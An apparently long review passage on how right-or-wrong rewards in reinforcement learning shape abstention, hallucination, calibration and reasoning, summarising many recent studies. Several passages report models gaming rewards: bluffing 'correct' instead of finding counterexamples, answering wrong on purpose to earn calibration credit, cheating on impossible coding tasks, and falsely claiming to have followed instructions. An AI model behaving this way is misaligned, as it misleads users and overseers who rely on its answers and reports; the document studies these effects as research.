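Suppose a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p on average, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above 0. A model asked for a stranger's birthday therefore has a higher expected reward if it names a date, even though it will be right only about once in 365 attempts.

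Now suppose a wrong answer costs k. Guessing earns p − (1 − p)k on average, which is more than 0 only if

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with k = 3 and 90% with k = 9.

If GRPO samples eight outputs for a question, and two are correct, three are wrong and three abstain, the right-or-wrong reward has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58, so the update suppresses "I don't know" as strongly as a false answer. The five outputs that gave an answer have an average advantage of +0.35, so training makes the model answer more often, although most of its answers to this question were wrong.

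Lowering the reward for both wrong answers and abstentions to −1 doesn't help, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which leaves the advantages unchanged. A wrong answer has to earn less than an abstention. If a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention 0, the advantages become +1.44 for correct outputs, +0.16 for abstentions and −1.12 for wrong ones. The advantage for abstaining is now slightly positive, as it should be, because only 40% of the answers given were right and these rewards favour answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

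If no output in the group is correct, the right-or-wrong reward gives all of them zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Training on an impossible question therefore can't directly discourage "I don't know". If a model stops abstaining on impossible questions, it must have learned to guess from questions it sometimes gets right.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about the tests that developers use to compare models. They prove that when a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. If two models know the same things but only one guesses when unsure, that model gets the higher score.

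"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each response from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still score an abstention below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

The paper argues that hallucination starts in pre-training, which would produce false statements even from error-free text because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These tests later give developers a reason to keep a model that guesses.

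Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and would say that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the formula above, solved for the penalty. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong guess does a quiz contestant no harm but might do great harm to someone asking about a drug dose. If the question states the threshold, one model can do well at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt this scoring, because a good score on a separate hallucination test may not make up for lower scores on the tests that people watch.

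The argument above is about which behaviour earns the highest score. A trained model may not have learned that behaviour, and a developer can train with a different reward from the one a benchmark uses.

### Abstention before and after training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured how often four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters abstained before and after training. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. They used PPO, which compares each output with a prediction from a second network rather than with the average of a group.

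On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterward. The rate fell for all four models on three sets of unanswerable questions, and in 8 of the 12 cases it ended at 1% or lower. The training problems came from real competitions and had answers, so the drop in "I don't know" answers must have spread from solvable problems to unsolvable ones.

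However, the models' refusal rates had little room to fall, since they began at an average of 0 to 20%, according to Song and colleagues. Their score also counts only the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that explained that the problem lacked information but left the box empty would have scored zero.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets containing questions that rest on false premises, leave out essential details or have no known answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

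Their best-known result is that two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. Both came from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, so the drop isn't direct evidence of what a right-or-wrong reward does.

Tülu 3 provides more relevant evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, which allows a proper before-and-after comparison. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then declined after RLVR, which covered only mathematics and instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results in the 70-billion-parameter version. But for questions with missing context, abstention dropped sharply earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data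 had few such questions.

Reasoning models often detect that a question may be unanswerable but answer it anyway. In AbstentionBench, their reasoning traces expressed more uncertainty than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that these models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't abstain accordingly. This is encouraging, because training a model to report what it already detects should be easier than training it to detect unanswerable questions in the first place.

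### Adding unanswerable problems

Song and colleagues tried to restore abstention by changing the training questions. They had o3-mini rewrite competition problems to make them unanswerable, for instance by deleting a number needed to solve them. The rewritten problems replaced 10% of the training set. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" scored 1 and anything else scored 0. On a solvable problem, only the correct answer scored 1, as before.

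The table shows each result without and then with the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Refused: unanswerable word problems | Refused: unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy: GSM8K | Accuracy: AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
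| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

Three of the models learned to refuse most unanswerable questions, including factual ones that were nothing like the training problems. Scores on GSM8K fell by 5 points or less. The drops on AMC 2023 look larger, but that test has only 40 questions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B dropped the most there but hardly learned to abstain, so some of the drops may be due to chance or to the smaller number of solvable training problems.

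The factual result calls for more caution because all 1,032 questions in that test are unanswerable, and the researchers did not test answerable factual questions. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would score 100%.

The share of unanswerable problems also affects when a model should guess. Suppose the model can't tell which problems are unanswerable, and answers solvable ones correctly with probability p. If 10% are unanswerable, abstaining earns 0.1 on average and answering earns 0.9p, so the model should answer when p is above about 11%. If 50% are unanswerable, it would do best never to answer. Real models can partly tell the difference, but the results show the same pressure to abstain. When half the problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on solvable ones was about 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and 25% for Llama, compared with 55% and 36% when none were. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,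 however, stayed between 50% and 53% at every share.

Good unanswerable problems are also hard to make. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and judged about 87% valid. Training on the rest would have rewarded the model for giving up on solvable problems or for spotting broken ones.

### A separate value for "I don't know"

This approach never rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know something that others do know, but a three-valued reward can. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. They compare this with a right-or-wrong reward on four sets of factual questions, using GRPO in both cases. The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without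 retrieved documents. The last column is the share left after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

| Documents | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | none (original model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | right-or-wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | none (original model) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | right-or-wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
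| Yes | three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention in both settings. False answers rose by 10 points without documents but fell by 6 points with them. The fall occurred because the model became much better at finding the answer. A right-or-wrong reward can therefore eliminate abstention and still reduce hallucination if accuracy rises enough.

The three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points for Llama and about 10 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with the right-or-wrong reward. Without documents, Llama gave 48.5 fewer answers per 100 questions and lost 5.7 correct ones, so an estimated 12% of the answers it gave up would have been right. For the other three combinations of model and setting, the estimate is 15% to 22%. These shares are all far below the 50% threshold, so on average the models abstained where they should have.

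Models trained with the three-valued reward probably declined to answer too often on the hardest questions. On MuSiQue, where each answer requires several facts, Qwen without documents got 13.2% right after right-or-wrong training and 3.6% after three-valued training. A user who can easily check answers might prefer the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

The training runs show how one reward can produce both effects. The three-valued reward favours abstaining when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. Wei and colleagues found that abstention rose on such questions, but fell over time when a group included both abstentions and a correct answer.

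### When the safe response takes over

Under the three-valued reward, the reward for abstaining is fixed, while the reward for answering depends on whether the answer is correct. If the reward for abstaining is too high, the model may stop answering altogether. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when this happens.

Their main example is a model that has to judge whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. Or it can answer "correct", which no set of tests can fully confirm. The reward pays b for "correct" without checking it and r for "buggy" with a working counterexample. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that earns b every time. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. The attempt is the better choice when

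pr / b > 1

One of their models, a 3-billion-parameter coding model, found working counterexamples 73.5% of the time. If the reward for answering "correct" is 1, the reward for a working counterexample must be more than 1.36 to make up for the failed attempts.

The researchers tested the rule more closely on logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded the answer "it follows" without requiring proof, so that it played the same role as "correct". They define a model's honesty as how well it recognises conclusions that don't follow. Across the puzzles, two code models and an abstention task, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed into bluffing.

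Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the checker rewards only attempts that work, so the model gets better at them and p rises. Bottman and Oblomkov describe the result as a race, in which attempts have to improve before bluffs replace them. At a ratio of 0.95, four runs fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. As a control, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but better attempts did not increase it, and every lottery run that started below the threshold collapsed.

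Runs slightly above 1 often got worse before they got better. On functions that really are correct, "correct" is the right answer, and reinforcing it there makes the model say it about buggy functions too. For a while this pull can outweigh the reward for counterexamples. The full condition for honesty to rise at a given step is

p̃r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the current success rate, weighted toward the questions on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the strength of the pull. As the model settles on the right verdict for correct functions, κ shrinks and honesty recovers. In the puzzles, honesty dipped from 99% to between 84% and 94%. In the code models, at a ratio of 1.25, it fell almost to zero, then began to recover and was still rising when training ended.

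This may also help explain why models stop abstaining on impossible questions, even though those questions provide no training signal. In the puzzle model, an update on one question initially moved the verdict on every other question by nearly the same amount. If "I don't know" behaves like these verdicts, suppressing it on solvable problems would suppress it everywhere, including on impossible ones.

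Removing the correct functions from training eliminated the dip, but within 30 steps the model labelled every correct function buggy. Rewarding counterexamples too heavily has a milder version of the same effect. The researchers predicted a ceiling at a ratio of about 2.2 for the code models, above which training would also push them to label correct functions buggy. At a ratio of 2, the two models still labelled 79% and 78% of correct functions correct after 100 steps, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, the figures were only 45% and 52%.

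The researchers therefore suggest setting a high reward at first, then lowering it once the model's success rate has risen. On the harder puzzles, they first trained a model with rewards only for proven verdicts, then switched to a ratio of 0.92, calculated from the original success rate. It stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When the same model was trained at 0.92 from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, then ended between 20% and 47%.

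The rule also applies to abstention, but here "I don't know" is the safe response, and a collapse means that the model stops answering. Adding the penalty k to every reward makes abstaining worth k and a correct answer worth 1 + k, so the condition for answering is again p > k/(1 + k). Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on GSM8K with a model that was right 70% of the time. It kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it ended up answering at most 3% of the questions. Ideally, it would have kept answering the questions it was more than 90% likely to get right. A strict penalty from the start can evidently stop the model from separating those questions from the rest, so a developer who wants a 90% bar may do better to raise the penalty gradually. The researchers did not test this for abstention.

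These are small experiments. The models have 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, training lasted at most 200 steps, and each code result comes from a single run. The researchers also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They calculate that including it would lower the threshold for one of the puzzle models to r = b, so the exact rule doesn't apply to standard GRPO.

The collapsed puzzle models could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before training. In ten collapsed models, this classifier still ranked a random pair of puzzles in the right order 92% to 99% of the time.

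### Paying for stated confidence

A three-valued reward trains the model to use one fixed confidence threshold for answering. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead trains the model to give an answer and a confidence q, so that users can choose their own threshold. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. With a confidence of 0.7, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.49 = −0.49.

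If the model is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns only 0.40. In general, stating the honest confidence q = p earns the highest average reward, p². This average always rises with p, so the model gains nothing by deliberately giving a bad answer.

Another common scoring rule, the logarithmic one, lacks this property when added to correctness in the same way. A model that is right 34% of the time and states 34% confidence would get an average reward of about −0.30, but it could get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. On a toy task, a model trained with the logarithmic rule did this, ending with perfectly calibrated confidence and an accuracy of 0. With the Brier score, accuracy was 34.4% and the average calibration error was 0.02. Calibration alone is therefore a poor target, because a model that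 is always wrong can still be perfectly calibrated.

Stated confidence helps only if somebody uses it. A person who reads the answer but ignores the model's confidence is no better off than if the model had guessed without stating any.

### Crediting supported steps

The rewards described so far score only the final response. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) also score the reasoning, on questions that come with documents. They call a step "faithful" if it is supported by the evidence needed for the answer, whether or not the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

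Their reward for the final response depends on the model's rates of correct responses (x₀) and hallucinations (y₀) before training. A correct response scores y₀, a needless refusal scores 0, and a hallucination scores −x₀. The reward therefore favours answering only when the chance of being correct is above x₀/(x₀ + y₀). This threshold is 44% for a model that starts with 40% correct and 50% hallucinated, and 89% for one that starts with 80% and 10%. The threshold is higher for models that start out better, which may not be what a particular user needs.

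A verifier then checks each step against the evidence. If the output has a positive advantage, supported steps receive full credit and unsupported ones only a fraction of it. If the advantage is negative, unsupported steps receive the full penalty and supported steps a reduced penalty. A lucky guess based on an irrelevant document therefore earns less credit than a sound argument. Standard GRPO can't make this distinction, because it gives every token the same advantage.

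Gui and colleagues report that, compared with earlier RLVR methods, their method reduced hallucination by an average of 4.7 points and raised correctness by 1.6 points on three sets of questions that require several facts. Accuracy on mathematics, which the training did not include, rose by more than 10 points. So a model can learn to abstain without losing accuracy, at least when the training also improves its reasoning. But the method requires someone to know in advance which evidence each question needs, and this is known for few open-ended questions.

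### Errors that people miss

Some false answers do more harm than others because readers are less likely to catch them. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied this in models that answer questions about images. Most people will notice if a model calls a cloudy sky clear, but they may not notice if it wrongly calls a boat wooden.

The researchers had 65 volunteers judge whether statements matched images. Five people judged each statement, with a limit of 20 seconds. Their training method, DAPO-V, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty for an error in proportion to 1 − a, where a is the share of volunteers who judged the item correctly. The penalty for an error on an item that only 20% of people got right is four times as large as for one that 80% got right. The overall size of the penalty rises whenever the model makes too many hard-to-spot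 errors.

Ten people then judged 100 false image descriptions from each version of one model. They detected 70% of the errors from the original model, 60% from the version trained for correctness alone and 77% from the version trained with DAPO-V. Training for correctness removed many obvious errors, and those that remain may be harder to detect, so the drop to 60% doesn't necessarily mean that training made the model more deceptive.

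Accuracy on test questions with hard-to-spot errors was 6 to 10 points higher with DAPO-V than with correctness-only training, and overall accuracy rose in all three models. However, an abstention gets the same reward as an error, so guessing is still better than abstaining. Pang and colleagues also had to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it would have cancelled the difference between large and small penalties when outputs are simply right or wrong.

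The table compares the formulas and their costs. The accuracy figures come from different models and tests, so their sizes aren't comparable.

| Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | baseline |
| 10% unanswerable problems | 1 | 1 if unanswerable, otherwise 0 | 0 | about 11% if the model can't tell them apart | 0 to −5 points on GSM8K |
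| Three-valued | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% | −6 to −10 points |
| Scaled to the starting model | y₀ | 0 if answerable, y₀ if not | −x₀ | x₀/(x₀ + y₀) | +1.6 points on average |
| Stated confidence | 1 − (1 − q)² | no separate value | −q² | always, with an honest q | tested here on a toy task |
| Weighted by human detection | 1 | same as wrong | proportional to −(1 − a) | 0% | +0.5 to +2.8 points |

### Rewarding a separate confession

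OpenAI has tried keeping the reward for the answer unchanged and having the model write a confession after it answers. In the confession, the model reports whether it followed its instructions and where it took shortcuts or was unsure. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

The separation matters because a single grade for the whole response can penalise honesty. If the grader gives higher scores to answers that sound well checked, admitting to a guess lowers the reward. A model that admits the guess in a separately graded confession keeps its reward for the answer and is also rewarded for honesty.

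A confession doesn't stop the model from guessing, so it helps only users or monitoring systems that read it. It also can't reveal errors the model hasn't detected, which may include a confident mistake about somebody's birthday. The grader needs some way to tell whether a confession is true. For false claims about running code, it can check the record of the model's actions. If developers used confessions to lower the reward for the answers they describe, training would again reward the model for hiding its guesses.

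## Is the outcome reward the cause?

A right-or-wrong reward favors guessing over abstaining, and models trained with one abstain less, so theory and experiments both indicate that the reward reduces abstention. The evidence that the reward is the cause is less complete for the other qualities, because developers rarely change only the reward. A new reasoning model usually also has new training data, longer outputs and another round of fine-tuning, and any of these could make its traces harder to read or its answers less accurate.

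### The argument in four premises

The claim that outcome-only reward damaged a quality rests on four premises:

1. The reward does not score the quality.
2. Training changed the model's outputs enough to affect the quality.
3. The quality was better before training.
4. Nothing else in the training or the testing explains the change.

If all four hold, reinforcement learning lowered the quality and the reward did not protect it. The reward may still not have pushed the quality down, because all four would also hold if the quality had merely drifted. To show that the reward conflicted with the quality, researchers need evidence that outputs without the quality earned more reward than outputs with it.

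A reward for correct answers doesn't score qualities such as clear writing, but it may still protect them, because it indirectly favours whatever helps a model reach those answers. If clear writing prevented mistakes, training would preserve it. Many released models also had other rewards. R1's included terms for language and human preferences, and outsiders don't know what o3's included. The argument that outcome-only reward is the cause therefore works best for research runs whose full reward is public.

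Training may also change a model less than its scores suggest. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give, since a base model often catches up if it gets enough attempts. On this view, the base model could already produce the garbled and mixed-language outputs, but training can still make responses worse by making a rare style common. In the Tina-Open-RS1 run that Li and colleagues examined, the share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100%, although the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Yao and colleagues compared how much different training methods changed models' parameters and concluded that forgetting could not by itself explain the increase in hallucination.

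Claims that a quality was better before reinforcement learning often lack a suitable baseline. None of the maintainability studies above tested the same model before and after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3-Base's output is too rambling to be a fair baseline for R1-Zero's language mixing. If a base model never learned to explain its steps, its reasoning may already have been hard to read.

The last premise is the hardest to defend because researchers can't list every alternative cause. They can individually rule out the causes they think of, but only an experiment that changes nothing except the reward can also rule out the rest.

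### How strong is the evidence for each quality?

Five kinds of evidence bear on the cause. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. Ablations that change only the reward. The data, algorithm and starting model are the same in both runs, so a difference larger than chance comes from the reward.
2. Measurements within one run. If a quality declines steadily over training, it was present at the start, but the questions or the sampling temperature could be responsible.
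3. Before-and-after comparisons. These also use one model, but with only two measurements and often several stages of training in between.
4. Comparisons between different models. The models may differ in size, data and every stage of training.
5. Comparisons with humans. These can show that a model does badly, but a model that never learned to do better would give the same result.

This ranking is only about causes. A project's maintainers may judge code better than any metric, but their verdict on a finished model can't show which stage of training produced the faults.

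The table gives the strongest kind of evidence for each quality.

| Quality | Strongest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to one language | Reward ablation | Consistency fell without a language reward and held steady with one |
| Willingness to abstain | Reward ablation | Llama abstained on 0% of questions after right-or-wrong training and 48.5% after three-valued training |
| Avoiding false answers | Reward ablation | The same change of reward cut false answers from 63.3% to 20.5% |
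| Readability | Within one run | People checked a model's solutions less accurately as its training went on |
| Honest reports of its own actions | Different models | o1 falsely claimed to have followed instructions more often than o1-preview |
| Code that isn't overfit | Different models | Cheating rates on impossible tasks varied widely between models |
| Maintainability | Comparison with humans | Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, after adjustment for their strictness with human patches |

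The ablation on false answers shows that the reward can control how often a model gives them. It does not show that right-or-wrong training always makes them more common, because false answers fell under both rewards when the models had documents to consult.

The language ablation has a different limitation. DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency, which would probably improve consistency whatever had reduced it, so an improvement does not show that the outcome reward was the cause. A stricter control would remove only the link between reward and correctness, as Bottman and Oblomkov did with their lottery.

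The reward may have affected even the items that rank low in the table. Overfit code passes its tests by definition, so the reward can't penalise it, and Anthropic found special-casing in its own training transcripts. But no one has published how often one model writes such code before and after training. The evidence is probably so uneven partly because programs can easily measure language and abstention, while measuring maintainability takes a reviewer or another round of changes.

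The evidence that language mixing earns more reward is promising but limited. In the Tina run, mixed responses initially scored 0.44 on average and single-language ones 0.28. Mixed responses stayed ahead until step 800, but by step 1,200 single-language responses scored higher, 0.61 to 0.56. Mixing still rose from 86% of responses at step 1,200 to 100% by step 1,800. That rise could be drift, or the reversal in scores could be chance. All the published shares are multiples of 1/64, so each checkpoint may have as few as 64 responses, and only nine of those at step 1,200 would be in a single language. *x1* (2026), a paper on a model that adapts the language it reasons in, compares the model's responses with those of the model it started from. On a multilingual version of the AIME competition, responses with more mixing had a net benefit of 0.85%, compared with 0.11% for those with less. On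 easier problems the figures were almost equal, at 0.26% and 0.21%. These are correlations, so they don't establish that mixing caused the benefit.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter test to hallucination in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*. They look for a single change that improves reasoning and reduces factual reliability, each by more than a preset margin, with the other training choices, the test questions and the graders held fixed. None of the 58 sources they reviewed met this standard, even when they relaxed the requirements on margins and statistical uncertainty. They stress that this leaves the trade-off unresolved and doesn't rule out harm. Their standard also requires a separate measure of reasoning, which we don't need in order to know whether a reward increases false answers.

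They rate the idea that rewards favour answering as supported by several compatible findings, and describe the experiment still missing. Researchers would start from one checkpoint, assign different rewards at random, repeat each run with several seeds, and keep the data, budget and optimisation the same. They would then count hallucinations, useful answers and needless refusals on the same questions.

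### Rival causes

The balance of languages in pre-training helps determine which languages a model mixes and how easily it switches away from the user's language, but it can't by itself explain why mixing increases during reinforcement learning. It also has no obvious connection to overfit code or abstention.

Supervised fine-tuning on another model's outputs is a more serious alternative explanation, especially for abstention. Tu and colleagues counted how many factual questions models left unanswered. "Shared accuracy" and the calibration error cover only questions that all the compared models attempted.

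| Model | Training | Not attempted | Shared accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | ordinary assistant | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | fine-tuned on R1's outputs | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | includes reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary assistant | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | includes reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

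The 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's outputs left 91% fewer questions unanswered than the ordinary assistant, and the one with reinforcement learning left no fewer than the fine-tuned model. The pattern was similar at 32 billion parameters, where the assistant left 2,492 questions unanswered, the fine-tuned model 76 and the one with reinforcement learning 63. A low refusal rate in a finished reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that its reward caused the low rate. However, R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned models may have copied a habit that a reward created. Fine-tuning also can't explain the results of Song and colleagues, whose models went straight into reinforcement learning and then refused less often.

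Fine-tuning is a rival explanation for factual errors too. Yao and colleagues tested five models that had only been fine-tuned on reasoning examples, and each had lower average accuracy across two factual tests than its starting model, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Li and Ng's *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports much higher hallucination rates after large-scale training with either reinforcement learning or long reasoning examples. They examined 200 cases by hand and found that most errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. They suggest outcome reward may be responsible because it ignores those steps. But the models trained on examples had no outcome reward at that stage and still did worse, so the reward can't be the whole explanation.

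The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* presents these two studies as disagreeing about whether fine-tuning before reinforcement learning prevents hallucination. Part of the disagreement may come from their different tests. Yao and colleagues counted correct short answers, while Li and Ng counted untruthful answers and incorrect judgements about statements. A model could recall more facts and also become worse at rejecting false statements.

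Model size stays the same during training, so it can't explain why a model's score changes, but it may affect how much damage the training does. The calibration error in the table above is higher for the 14-billion-parameter reasoning models than for the assistant, but lower for R1 than for V3. These models also differ in their data, so size is only one possible reason. Earlier results on factual recall, and on whether a trace is enough to work out the answer, were also better for larger models.

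A high sampling temperature can produce incoherent text without any learning, because it makes unlikely tokens more common. *DeepSeek-R1* says DeepSeek lowered the temperature to 0.7 for the second stage of reinforcement learning because higher values led to incoherent output. But temperature alone can't explain the gibberish that persisted in some small models after researchers lowered the temperature. In those models, as in the Ukrainian run, a high temperature probably produced unusual outputs that the updates then made more common.

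A model has more chances to switch languages or make a false claim in a longer output. For language mixing, we can account for length by measuring the average number of tokens between switches. On Chinese problems, Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched once every 217 tokens, its base model once every 668, and the ordinary assistant built from that base once every 1,987. Length alone therefore can't explain QwQ's mixing. Difficulty may explain some of it, because Wang and colleagues found that mixing increases on harder tasks, which also tend to produce longer traces.

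Length is a more plausible alternative explanation for reduced readability, because OpenAI's contractors had 45 seconds for each solution, regardless of its length. But reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen outputs. Tu and colleagues report a typical output of 11,394 tokens on mathematics problems for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and 6,330 for DeepScaleR-1.5B, which was made by training that model with further reinforcement learning.

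Changes in how a model is tested can make it seem to have gotten worse when the model itself hasn't changed. R1's illegibility score varied with the company hosting it, and greedy decoding may have affected the comparison between R1-Zero's language mixing and R1's. Only a comparison under identical conditions can rule this out, and users' reports about deployed systems never provide one.

### Which costs are real, and which gains are not

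Tu and colleagues examine such measurement problems in detail, but their main target is the gains that developers report for RLVR, not the losses. They accept three costs as real and call them the RLVR tax:

- Models abstain less and become overconfident.
- They follow instructions less reliably, particularly in long outputs.
- Their longer traces can reveal private information and make them easier to manipulate into unsafe answers.

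They add that RLVR doesn't always cause these harms, and that fine-tuning on reasoning examples and training on human feedback can have similar effects. They cite one study in which RLVR improved how well models followed unfamiliar instructions. They did not run ablations of the reward because these would have required new training runs, so they can't tell how much of the harm comes from the reward.

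They argue that three measurement problems inflate many of the gains. The simplest is an unequal evaluation budget, such as giving a trained model many attempts at each problem and its baseline only one. To see how much the test setup matters, they retested several trained models with the same prompts, budgets and grader. The published score was higher than theirs in eight of 14 comparisons and lower in the other six. The largest gap was for Open-RS3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a published score of 46.7% on AIME 2024. They measured 30.9%, about the same as the 31.2% scored by the model it was trained from.

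Other gains held up. DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 51.6% in their test, compared with 15.6% for its base model. That difference is much too large to come from random seeds and decoding settings, which Tu and colleagues say can move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points in either direction.

Calibration is the second problem. Most benchmarks reward guessing, so a model that abstains less can appear more capable. Tu and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, calibration and accuracy on shared questions alongside every headline score.

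The third is contamination, where test problems appear in the training data. Tu and colleagues gave models only the first 80% of each problem and had them complete it. Qwen2.5-32B reached the correct answer on 60.0% of MATH-500 problems, but on only 3.3% of problems from AIME 2025, a newer competition. A smaller Llama model scored 2.8% on MATH-500. Answering 60% of problems without the end of the question strongly suggests memorisation, although AIME's greater difficulty may explain some of the gap between the two benchmarks.

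Contamination may also affect the evidence on language mixing. QwQ-32B-Preview, which comes from Qwen2.5-32B, lost 5.6 points on MATH500 when Li and colleagues blocked English. If the model had memorised those problems in English, it might have needed English to recall the solutions. That would fit with the model doing better without English on the Gaokao problems, which were originally in Chinese. This is speculation, but repeating the experiment on newly written problems would test it.

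None of these problems accounts for the drop in abstention that Song and colleagues found. They gave each model the same unanswerable questions before and after training, and memorised solutions would not help with questions that have no answer.

### Outcome reward can favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a reason to expect some unscored qualities to improve. They prove that GRPO can favour correct reasoning even when the reward depends only on the answer. Let α be the chance that a trace with correct reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance for a trace with flawed reasoning. Their proof has three assumptions:

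- Correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often, so α > β. They call this the logic prior.
- Each group contains both right and wrong answers.
- Each group is large enough for its average to be stable.

If a share p of the traces have correct reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

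For example, suppose 40% of traces have correct reasoning. These reach the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed traces reach it 30% of the time. Correct reasoning then has an average advantage of about +0.72 and flawed reasoning about −0.48. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, although some flawed traces also earn the full reward. The proof covers only the training questions, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

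They test that separately with a measure called CoT-Pass@K. The ordinary measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct. If four of a model's 16 attempts have the right answer, and only one of those four also has correct reasoning, its Pass@4 is 73% and its CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

The difference matters because a base model can reach the right answer by luck. On one AIME problem about a rhombus, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square and still got the correct answer, 480. With enough attempts, the base model caught up with the trained model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on Pass@K. But on CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The gap was smaller on easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many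 physics problems.

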